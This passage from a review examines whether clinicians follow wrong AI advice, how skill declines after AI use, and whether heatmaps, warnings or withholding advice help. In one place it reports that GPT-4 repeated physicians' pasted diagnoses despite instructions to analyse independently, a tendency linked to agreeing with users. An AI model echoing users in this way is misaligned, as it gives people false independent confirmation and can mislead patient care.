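Second readers didn't defer to the AI more than to people. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also made more corrections when they knew who had done the first reading. The paper gives correction rates of 19.1% when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. These rates can't be shares of the first readers' errors, because second readers corrected 213 of those 446 errors, or 48%. The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms over large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses.

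The readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases, they didn't know that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's many false alarms may have overloaded the readers, or that its boxes may have fitted the tumours badly.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British screening centres and replaced the second human reader's decision with that of a Google AI. Where the centre's rules required arbitration, usually because the two readings disagreed, a joint decision was made by pairs drawn from 22 readers, who could see what the AI had marked.

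The women's later records showed which of them had a cancer that the original screening had missed. Some of these cancers caused symptoms before the next screening, and others came to light at the next screening three years later. The table gives the share of women with cancer whom at least one reader wanted to recall for more tests, and the share still recalled after arbitration:

| When the cancer came to light | Two humans: before | Two humans: after | Human and AI: before | Human and AI: after |
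|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the combination of human and AI flagged 44 of the 136 cancers found between screenings, about twice as many as two human readers did. After arbitration, only 12 of those 44 were still flagged. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recalls of 93 women. They also overruled 74% of its recalls of women without cancer, which prevented many unnecessary tests. Overall, the AI arrangement was no worse than two human readers and needed about half as many initial readings, but it required 53% more arbitrations.

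The arbitrators had reasons for some of the 93 decisions. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still rejected its finding. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms that the arbitrators could see and the AI couldn't use, and the arbitrators may have been reassured by a lack of change since the last screening.

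In both mammography studies, people reviewing the AI's work tended to reject its false alarms and some of its correct findings, as the film-review workers did. Neither study found the amplification that the noradrenaline example illustrates, but both had conditions that make it less likely. The reviewers were specialists whose only job was to check the images, and in Warren's study they worked in pairs, whereas a tired senior doctor who takes a phone call about a dose has less information to judge it by.

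Screening programmes can keep the opinions separate for longer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and saw the AI's result only at a later consensus meeting, where they discussed any mammogram that either of them had found suspicious or that the AI had given its highest risk score. The AI's result therefore couldn't influence their individual readings, but it could still influence the joint decision. To keep that decision independent too, someone at the meeting would have to judge the images before learning what the AI had found.

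## Does the effect persist after the advice is gone?

Suppose a hospital's sepsis software regularly recommends too little fluid for elderly patients, and one day it goes down. A doctor who has used it for months might keep giving elderly patients too little because she has learned its mistake. Or she might not have learned the mistake, but have become worse at choosing doses in general from lack of practice. If the software had kept running, she might never have realised from her patients' outcomes that it was wrong.

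The experiments in earlier sections measured decisions made with the advice in view or just after it appeared, so they can't show what happens after the advice is gone. The best evidence on copied errors comes from students and online volunteers. Doctors took part in the research on lost skill and on learning from outcomes, although the latter used an invented disease.

### Copying the AI's error

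Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose a fictitious syndrome from images of "tissue samples". Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and a simple rule determined the diagnosis. For example, a sample might be positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. About half of the students also saw a label above each image, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI.

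The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples. The ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark were negative but labelled positive. Students who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students who worked alone.

Two further experiments tested what happened without the labels. In the second, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples, half of them with the AI, and then everyone classified another 25 without it. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in one order or the other. The table shows how often they misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells:

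| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was gone, people who had used it kept making its error on samples that participants who had never used it nearly always got right. The former users made very few mistakes on other samples. How much of the error remained is less clear, because the error rate fell by about half in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third, even though participants in the third had seen fewer of the AI's labels.

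One possible reason is that people needed time to get back into the habit of looking carefully. Another is that they had learned a wrong rule from the AI. Vicente and Matute could partly separate these explanations because the unaided phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.72 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.65 for people who hadn't used it yet. The difference was smaller in the second experiment, at 2.91 against 2.15. Inattention alone wouldn't explain why people leaned the same way as the AI, so these results favour a learned rule.

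Noticing the AI's mistakes didn't reliably protect people from being misled. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its recommendations. Practising alone first didn't help much either. Participants got 93% of the critical samples right without the AI, but only 63% once it started giving recommendations.

Vicente and Matute conclude that biased recommendations can influence people in the long term. But the unaided phase came in the same session as the aided one, so the experiments don't show whether the error would have lasted until the next day. The participants had also learned the rule only minutes before they used the AI. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans has much more experience to weigh against an AI's mistaken advice.

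There is some evidence that clinicians can pick up an AI's way of deciding. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the criteria behind the predictions. If so, the same process could improve doctors' unaided decisions when the criteria are good.

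### Physicians who didn't learn from their patients

A doctor might unlearn an AI's error if she could see what happened to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered.

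The drug's effectiveness did not depend on the patient's label. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

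| | First experiment (drug works) | Second experiment (drug is useless) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, high-sensitivity label | 89% | 78% |
| Patients treated, low-sensitivity label | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, high-sensitivity label | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, low-sensitivity label | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both labels | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability after 60 patients for whom its labels had been worthless. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Ratings were not detectably related to how many patients of each type a physician treated. Vinas and colleagues didn't ask about reliability in the second experiment.

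In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices could have made the labels look accurate. They withheld a working drug from 44% of patients with the low-sensitivity label but only 11% of those with the high-sensitivity label. At those rates, about 48% of the low-sensitivity group would recover, compared with 65% of the high-sensitivity group. A physician who compared the groups without separating treated from untreated patients would have seen a difference that matched the AI's labels.

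That can't have happened in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of label or treatment. Some invented numbers show how a useless drug can still seem to work, and to work better for one group. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and mainly treats those whom the AI expects to respond:

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Untreated | Recovered without the drug |
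|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to respond | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Unlikely to respond | 20 | 14 | 30 | 21 |

The recovery rate is 70% in all four groups. To judge the drug, the doctor should subtract the recovery rate without it from the rate with it. *When Success Is Not Enough* describes this difference as the standard measure of how strongly a cause and an outcome are linked. Here it is zero for both labels. But the doctor may remember mainly the 28 patients in the first row who recovered after taking the drug. She left only ten similar patients untreated, which gives her little to compare them with, since five or nine of those ten could easily have recovered by luck alone. In the second row, she saw only 14 recoveries after treatment, which may seem to confirm that the drug works less well for these patients.

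*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, an earlier study with members of the public, found the same errors. It explains that people often come to believe in a useless treatment when they use it a lot and patients often recover, as happens with illnesses that clear up by themselves. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that teaching can help. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with research training might be more likely to question the labels, but they didn't test this.

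The ratings suggest that many physicians ignored the untreated patients. For patients with the high-sensitivity label, the average rating was almost the same in both experiments, although the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in one and had no effect in the other. Both averages are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, and some physicians may have thought "effectiveness" meant that percentage.

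But the physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for patients with the low-sensitivity label, even though treated patients with that label recovered just as often. Physicians who treated more of these patients gave higher ratings, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. This fits the explanation in the table, though physicians who already believed in the drug may have used it more.

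The 20-point gap is the best measure of the labels' effect. The physicians' belief in a useless drug is weaker evidence about AI, because no group treated patients without labels and some of that belief would probably have arisen anyway. No group received the same labels from a human, either. The earlier study didn't explicitly attribute its classification to an AI, so people may respond in much the same way to any official-looking category.

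Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be reasonable when the disease and the drug are both unfamiliar. So it made sense for the physicians to treat the supposedly sensitive patients first, but their confidence in the labels should have fallen as they saw the outcomes. They had unusually good conditions for learning, because they saw an immediate result for every patient and no other illnesses or treatments complicated the results.

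### Finding fewer polyps without AI

A doctor can also get worse at a task without having learned anything false. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline among 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. These doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the video.

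Four Polish centres introduced an AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, which used it on some dates and not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found advanced adenomas about as often in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, so the extra adenomas they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

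The trial's randomisation began only when the AI arrived, so it doesn't cover this comparison, and anything else that changed that winter could have affected the results. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload may have caused the decline. However, Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists may therefore not have been much busier overall.

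A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Even with the AI's help, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same period and 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think that using AI made the endoscopists worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, randomised trials may have overstated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the detection rates could also have fallen because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

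### Lost skill or redirected attention?

The journal published several replies. In one, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, a tool reliably takes over part of a task, and over time clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel.

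They argue that reallocation is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. That is reasonable, but their claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening goes beyond the data. The study found that endoscopists detected fewer adenomas, but it didn't measure where their attention had gone, whether they had improved at anything else, or how long they spent examining the bowel.

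Lack of practice also doesn't easily explain a decline within three months, because the endoscopists were still doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI during the second period. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks. In another reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image when they had AI assistance. That finding is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that their eyes also travelled less once the AI was off.

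In their own reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine. A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

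| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 is below that range, but the upper end of its interval was 0.89, so the two intervals overlap.

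Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to stop searching for themselves.

The inexperienced endoscopists seemed to benefit from the AI, so they are a better test of whether doctors do worse after the help ends than they did before it began. But they reached the last phase about a year and a half after the first, and ordinary experience could have made up for any skill they lost. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The trial would have missed a decline that affected only the detection of polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish study counted if they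 were adenomas.

### Why lost skill isn't anchoring

When an endoscopist misses an adenoma on a day without AI, the error is an ordinary failure to see it. It isn't anchoring, because the screen shows no AI mark to influence her judgement, or automation bias in the strict sense, because she has no AI output to rely on. Relying on the AI earlier may still have contributed to the miss by weakening her habit of searching.

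The Polish endoscopists' decline also differs from the copied errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments. People who copy an AI should repeat its mistakes but also get right what it gets right. The endoscopists missed more adenomas, the growths this kind of AI is good at finding. If the AI caused the decline, they had probably become less watchful, because endoscopists who had learned to judge images as it does should have found more adenomas on their own.

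## Does the way advice is shown change the effect?

A hospital can't remove the errors from an AI it has bought, but it can often decide when doctors see a recommendation, whether an explanation or a warning comes with it, and whether some recommendations appear at all. Researchers have tested whether each of these choices makes doctors follow wrong advice less often. Making doctors distrust every recommendation would have the same effect, so a fair test must also count the correct advice they reject or never see.

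The doctor in the earlier example was right 70% of the time on her own, and her AI was right 80% of the time. She accepted 30% of the advice that would mislead her and 60% of the advice that would correct her. Suppose a new display lowers the 30% to 15%. The AI could mislead her on 140 of every 1,000 patients, so she would make 21 fewer mistakes. But it could correct her on 240 of them, so if the display also lowers her acceptance of correcting advice from 60% to 51%, she would make about 22 more mistakes and the gain would disappear.

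If the AI is right 95% of the time, it could mislead the doctor about only 35 patients and correct her about 285. A safeguard that halved her acceptance of misleading advice would then prevent five mistakes, but a fall of two percentage points in her acceptance of correcting advice would cancel that benefit. As the AI becomes more accurate, a smaller fall is enough to cancel the safeguard's benefit.

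### Answering before seeing the advice

Making people think about a problem first can keep them from accepting advice too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this outside medicine in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Depending on the version, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than other people did.

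Pesapane and colleagues tested the first version on radiologists in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, which made the advice wrong but still plausible.

Radiologists followed altered, incorrect AI advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making a decision. When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to match the advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Pesapane and colleagues call the first rate automation bias and the second anchoring. These labels describe only when the advice appeared, not how it influenced the radiologist.

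A difference of four readings is no evidence that answering first helps, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Even if all the readings were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it.

The two rates also measure different things. The rate for radiologists who saw the advice first includes those who would have chosen the same wrong category without it, while the rate for those who answered first counts only those who abandoned a correct answer. On the unaltered cases, unaided readings were right 86.2% of the time. If that also held for the altered cases, about 155 of the 180 first readings were correct, and radiologists abandoned 39% of those after seeing the advice.

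Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading and a written record of it, but their own figures give little reason to expect this to stop radiologists from following wrong advice. Fogliato's study of veterinary radiologists offers more support for an unaided first reading, since the AI's flags had about half as much influence on those who answered before seeing them.

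### What answering first does to right advice

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

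| | AI's analysis first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Overall scores didn't differ significantly between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first (a gap of 3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the study had too few participants to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first may have led physicians to use less of the AI's good advice on these decisions, although this was one of several comparisons and the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

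The groups differed in more than the order. Physicians who answered first saw the comparison of the two analyses immediately, while the others could choose whether to look at it. In 10% of the cases where the physician answered first, GPT-4 left out the comparison.

Because those physicians had recorded an answer, Everett and colleagues could count how the advice changed it. The score for the diagnosis and next steps, out of four, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In total, physicians gained 102 points and lost 13, or almost eight gained for each one lost. That ratio depends on the quality of the advice. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 averaged 87% on its own, so the physicians had little wrong advice to resist. The trial therefore mostly shows how physicians used correct advice, and evidence on how radiologists handled wrong advice in each order comes from Pesapane's altered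 cases.

Physicians who answered first also influenced the AI. They pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and GPT-4 seems to have used them despite instructions to disregard them. In a random sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues link this to language models' tendency to agree with users.

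If the AI is given a physician's answer before it makes its recommendation, it could repeat her opinion, and she could mistake this for independent support. Software could avoid this by generating the recommendation before she types anything and showing it only after she has answered, so that neither answer influences the other.

The way GPT-4 delivered its advice may have mattered more than the order. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh's 2024 trial, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 gave no significant benefit. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the gains to their custom version, which gave every physician a full analysis of the case.

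That explanation is plausible, but the participants also differed. In the 2024 trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The 75% baseline is the score for physicians' first answers, which they then revised, so some of their improvement may have come from reconsidering the case. That can't explain the 85% scored by the physicians who saw the AI's analysis from the start.

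### Heatmaps and other explanations

Explanations might help doctors reject wrong advice by showing what it is based on. Medical imaging systems often use a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. If the highlighted area lies over healthy tissue, a radiologist has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

The radiologists in Pesapane's study read all 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with the AI's recommendations, and finally with heatmaps added. The heatmaps roughly halved how often wrong advice misled them, from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the advice first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. The heatmaps didn't seem to make them reject right advice, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, up from 86.2% unaided.

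However, everyone used the heatmaps last. The sessions were at least a month apart, but by the third, the radiologists had already read each mammogram twice and used an AI whose advice was wrong in 30% of cases. They may have remembered some images or become warier of the AI. A group that read the mammograms a third time without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

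The effect also appears smaller in the statistical models than in the raw percentages. After adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56 when the advice came first. With a starting rate of 36.1%, that gives roughly 24%, well above the observed 17.8%. When the advice came second, the adjusted multiplier was 0.61, which also gives about 24%.

It is also unclear why a heatmap would expose this type of error. The researchers had changed the AI's suspicion rating for the breast, but a heatmap shows only which area the AI responded to. If the heatmaps came from the AI's original analysis, they may not have matched the altered rating. For example, a bright patch over a lump would look odd beside a reassuring rating. A real AI error wouldn't necessarily produce such a mismatch, because the heatmap and the wrong rating would come from the same analysis.

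Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a less encouraging result in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They worked on two cases without AI and six with it, and the AI was systematically biased in three of those six. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see image-based explanations as well.

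Without AI, participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with it:

| AI's predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the damage from the biased AI by 2.3 points, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They didn't appear to remove the benefit clinicians got from the standard AI.

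In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A hospital doctor may see which part of an X-ray influenced the AI's output but lack the expertise to judge whether that part is relevant to heart failure.

Jabbour's trial deserves more weight than Pesapane's on whether explanations protect clinicians in general. It had 76 times as many participants, and it compared randomly assigned groups, so practice can't explain the result. Its biased predictions were also closer to a failure that could affect a whole hospital, because a biased model is repeatedly wrong about the same kind of patient.

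The two results may still be compatible. Halving the 11.3-point loss would have been an improvement of about 5.7 points, which is within Jabbour's confidence interval. Heatmaps may also help specialists more, because they can judge the highlighted area themselves. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists had the largest fall when they saw advice first, from 41.7% to 20.0%, but that group had only two people.

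Other research gives little reason to expect a large benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted parts of the image. The highlighting didn't improve accuracy significantly, even though the neurosurgeons, like Pesapane's radiologists, used the explanations last and could have benefited from practice. However, overall accuracy would hardly change if the explanations helped only on the few scans where the AI was wrong.

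Explanations made no detectable difference in Nagendran's on-screen dosing experiment either, and doctors in the simulated ward did not look at the explanations significantly longer when the advice was unsafe. An explanation can make people trust an AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. The same review describes a trial with 118 non-experts in which explanations that used altered images to show what would have changed the AI's answer scored higher for trust and satisfaction than two other kinds. Doctors who trust an AI more will make better decisions when it is right but worse ones when it is wrong.

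### Warning doctors about a particular case

Hospitals can also tell doctors how reliable the AI is. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested two ways of doing this in three experiments with an invented diagnostic task. One was to change how the description of the AI framed its accuracy. The paper concludes that warning people makes them less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but a doctor who gets only a general warning still doesn't know which recommendations are wrong.

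In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined general information with a warning about each case. Like their earlier trial, this one used physicians with AI training and six written cases, three of them with deliberate errors. The 72 physicians could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

The approach combined a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and as a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. A control group saw only the recommendations.

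Physicians who received the benchmark figure and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An effect of this size would be useful, since planted errors lowered the average score by 14.0 points in the researchers' earlier trial. But the interval is wide, and the true gain could be very small. The paper is also a preprint, posted in June 2026.

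The trial can't show which part helped, because everyone in the treatment group received both. Qazi and colleagues could have separated their effects by using four groups, with one receiving neither part, one only the benchmark figure, one only the traffic light and one both. This design would also have shown whether the two parts work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so on its own it could change how readily physicians accepted advice but not help them identify which advice to reject. In the signal detection model, it would mainly shift their threshold for accepting advice. The traffic light changed from case to case, so it could help them distinguish right advice from wrong. If the benchmark figure produced most of the gain, a hospital could show that one number instead of running the three extra models that the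 traffic light requires for each recommendation.

The 7.6-point gain also combines the warnings' effects on cases with right and wrong advice. If all six cases counted equally and the warnings made no difference when ChatGPT was right, physicians gained 15.2 points on the three altered cases. If red or amber lights made them reject some correct recommendations, the gain on the altered cases was larger.

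Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong, so the warnings had many errors to prevent. In a hospital where 5% of recommendations were wrong, a gain of 15.2 points on those cases would raise the average across all cases by only 0.76 points, and a loss of 0.8 points on the other 95% would cancel that gain.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to catch. A researcher put each one into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for another model to share it. But the other models might share errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, and then the light might turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make it more convincing. A trial using such errors would be a stricter test.

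Warnings can also fail when the AI's stated uncertainty is accurate. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main knee ligaments, on 200 MRI scans. Each AI diagnosis came with a confidence level and a colour. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely completely on the AI, particularly when its confidence was low.

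The AI nevertheless misled clinicians most often in a range where its stated confidence was 25%. No comparison group used the AI without the confidence levels, so showing them may have prevented some errors, but it clearly didn't prevent all of them. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, including one who said its mistakes were obvious.

### Withholding doubtful advice

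Wang and colleagues therefore considered withholding some of the advice. Their clinicians had read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. By comparing the 8,000 pairs of readings, the researchers could see where the AI had helped and where it had done harm.

The AI helped far more often than it harmed. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, as they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 833 readings and from a right answer to a wrong one in 132. When the AI was right, clinicians who had been wrong alone gave the right answer about 97% of the time. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer about 24% of the time. Making these clinicians more sceptical of the AI in general would have risked their rejecting a great deal of good advice.

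The harm was concentrated in scans where the AI was uncertain. It gave each scan a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that a tear was more likely. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict whether advice with a given score would correct or mislead a clinician. Between about 0.10 and 0.88, it was more likely to mislead. They then estimated what would have happened if the software had hidden its advice on the 16 scans in that range:

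| Out of 8,000 readings | All advice shown | Advice withheld for 16 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | 132 | 77 |
| Positive consultations | 833 | 806 |
| Total mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Withholding the advice would have prevented 55 negative consultations, a 42% reduction, but also 27 positive ones. Overall accuracy would have risen only from 96.4% to 96.7%, because clinicians already made few mistakes with the AI.

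No clinician worked with this system. For the 16 scans, the researchers replaced each clinician's answer with the one that person had given without AI. They also used the same scans and clinicians to choose the range and to estimate its benefit, which tends to make a rule look better than it will on new patients. The model took account of each scan's difficulty, judged by the same clinicians' unaided mistakes, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new scan.

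Clinicians might also behave differently if they knew the software sometimes withheld its advice. They would know from a blank space that the case was doubtful, and might look more carefully. But they might also trust the remaining recommendations more and check them less, so any errors in those recommendations could mislead more clinicians. The simulation can't capture either reaction.

The best range to withhold may also depend on the user. It was about 0.03 to 0.79 for sports-medicine experts and 0.13 to 0.89 for orthopaedic doctors without that training. Withholding advice in these ranges would have cut the experts' negative consultations from 14 to seven, but they would also have lost three of their 40 positive ones. The other doctors' negative consultations would have fallen from 68 to 41, and they would have lost 13 of their 542 positive ones.

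In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explore a related approach, in which a second model identifies predictions that the software should withhold. They are particularly concerned about AI that is less accurate for some groups of patients. Hiding the less accurate predictions could keep doctors from repeating the AI's bias. But doctors would then get less help with these patients, so a hospital would have to check that their unaided care was good enough.

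Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 227 radiologists, suggests also taking the doctor's uncertainty into account. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians would then get advice where his team found it most helpful, as long as the AI was confident when the clinician wasn't.

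The proposal to show AI advice only when doctors are unsure depends on them knowing when they need help. A radiologist who confidently overlooks a small pneumothorax wouldn't see the advice. In the simulated ward, physicians asked for help about as often when they had missed an unsafe dose as when they had caught it.

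## Do the experimental effects appear in real care?

Doctors do follow wrong computer advice in real care, and some have treated patients for a heart condition they didn't have. It is harder to tell whether this happens as often as in the experiments, because they differ from hospital work in ways that could overstate or understate the influence of wrong advice.

Most experiments give wrong advice far more often than a hospital would accept, in up to half of the cases in Qazi's two trials. This raises the number of negative consultations per case, but it could also make doctors suspicious, so that they follow a smaller share of the wrong recommendations than they would on a ward. The researchers also choose the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than those real software makes.

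No patient is at risk in these experiments, so doctors may check the advice less carefully than usual, which would exaggerate the influence of wrong advice. But they also face no blame for mistakes, so they have no reason to follow the software to protect themselves, which could make its influence look smaller than it is in real care.

Most participants also worked alone. In a hospital, a pharmacist or a senior colleague may catch a mistake before it does harm, so the experiments could overstate the danger to patients. But a colleague can pass on a mistake by reading a wrong diagnosis in the notes and treating it as settled.

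The participants often had more time than doctors have on a busy ward, which should have helped them notice errors. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis reviewing earlier research, links heavy workloads to greater reliance on software. In one of the experiments it covers, however, people did better when the task was harder. Volunteers who hurry through an online survey may check less than they would at work.

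Finally, participants know they are in a study. They may take more care because researchers will mark their answers, or pay more attention to the software because the study is about it. For example, the readers in a mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* had training on the software and knew the research was about it.

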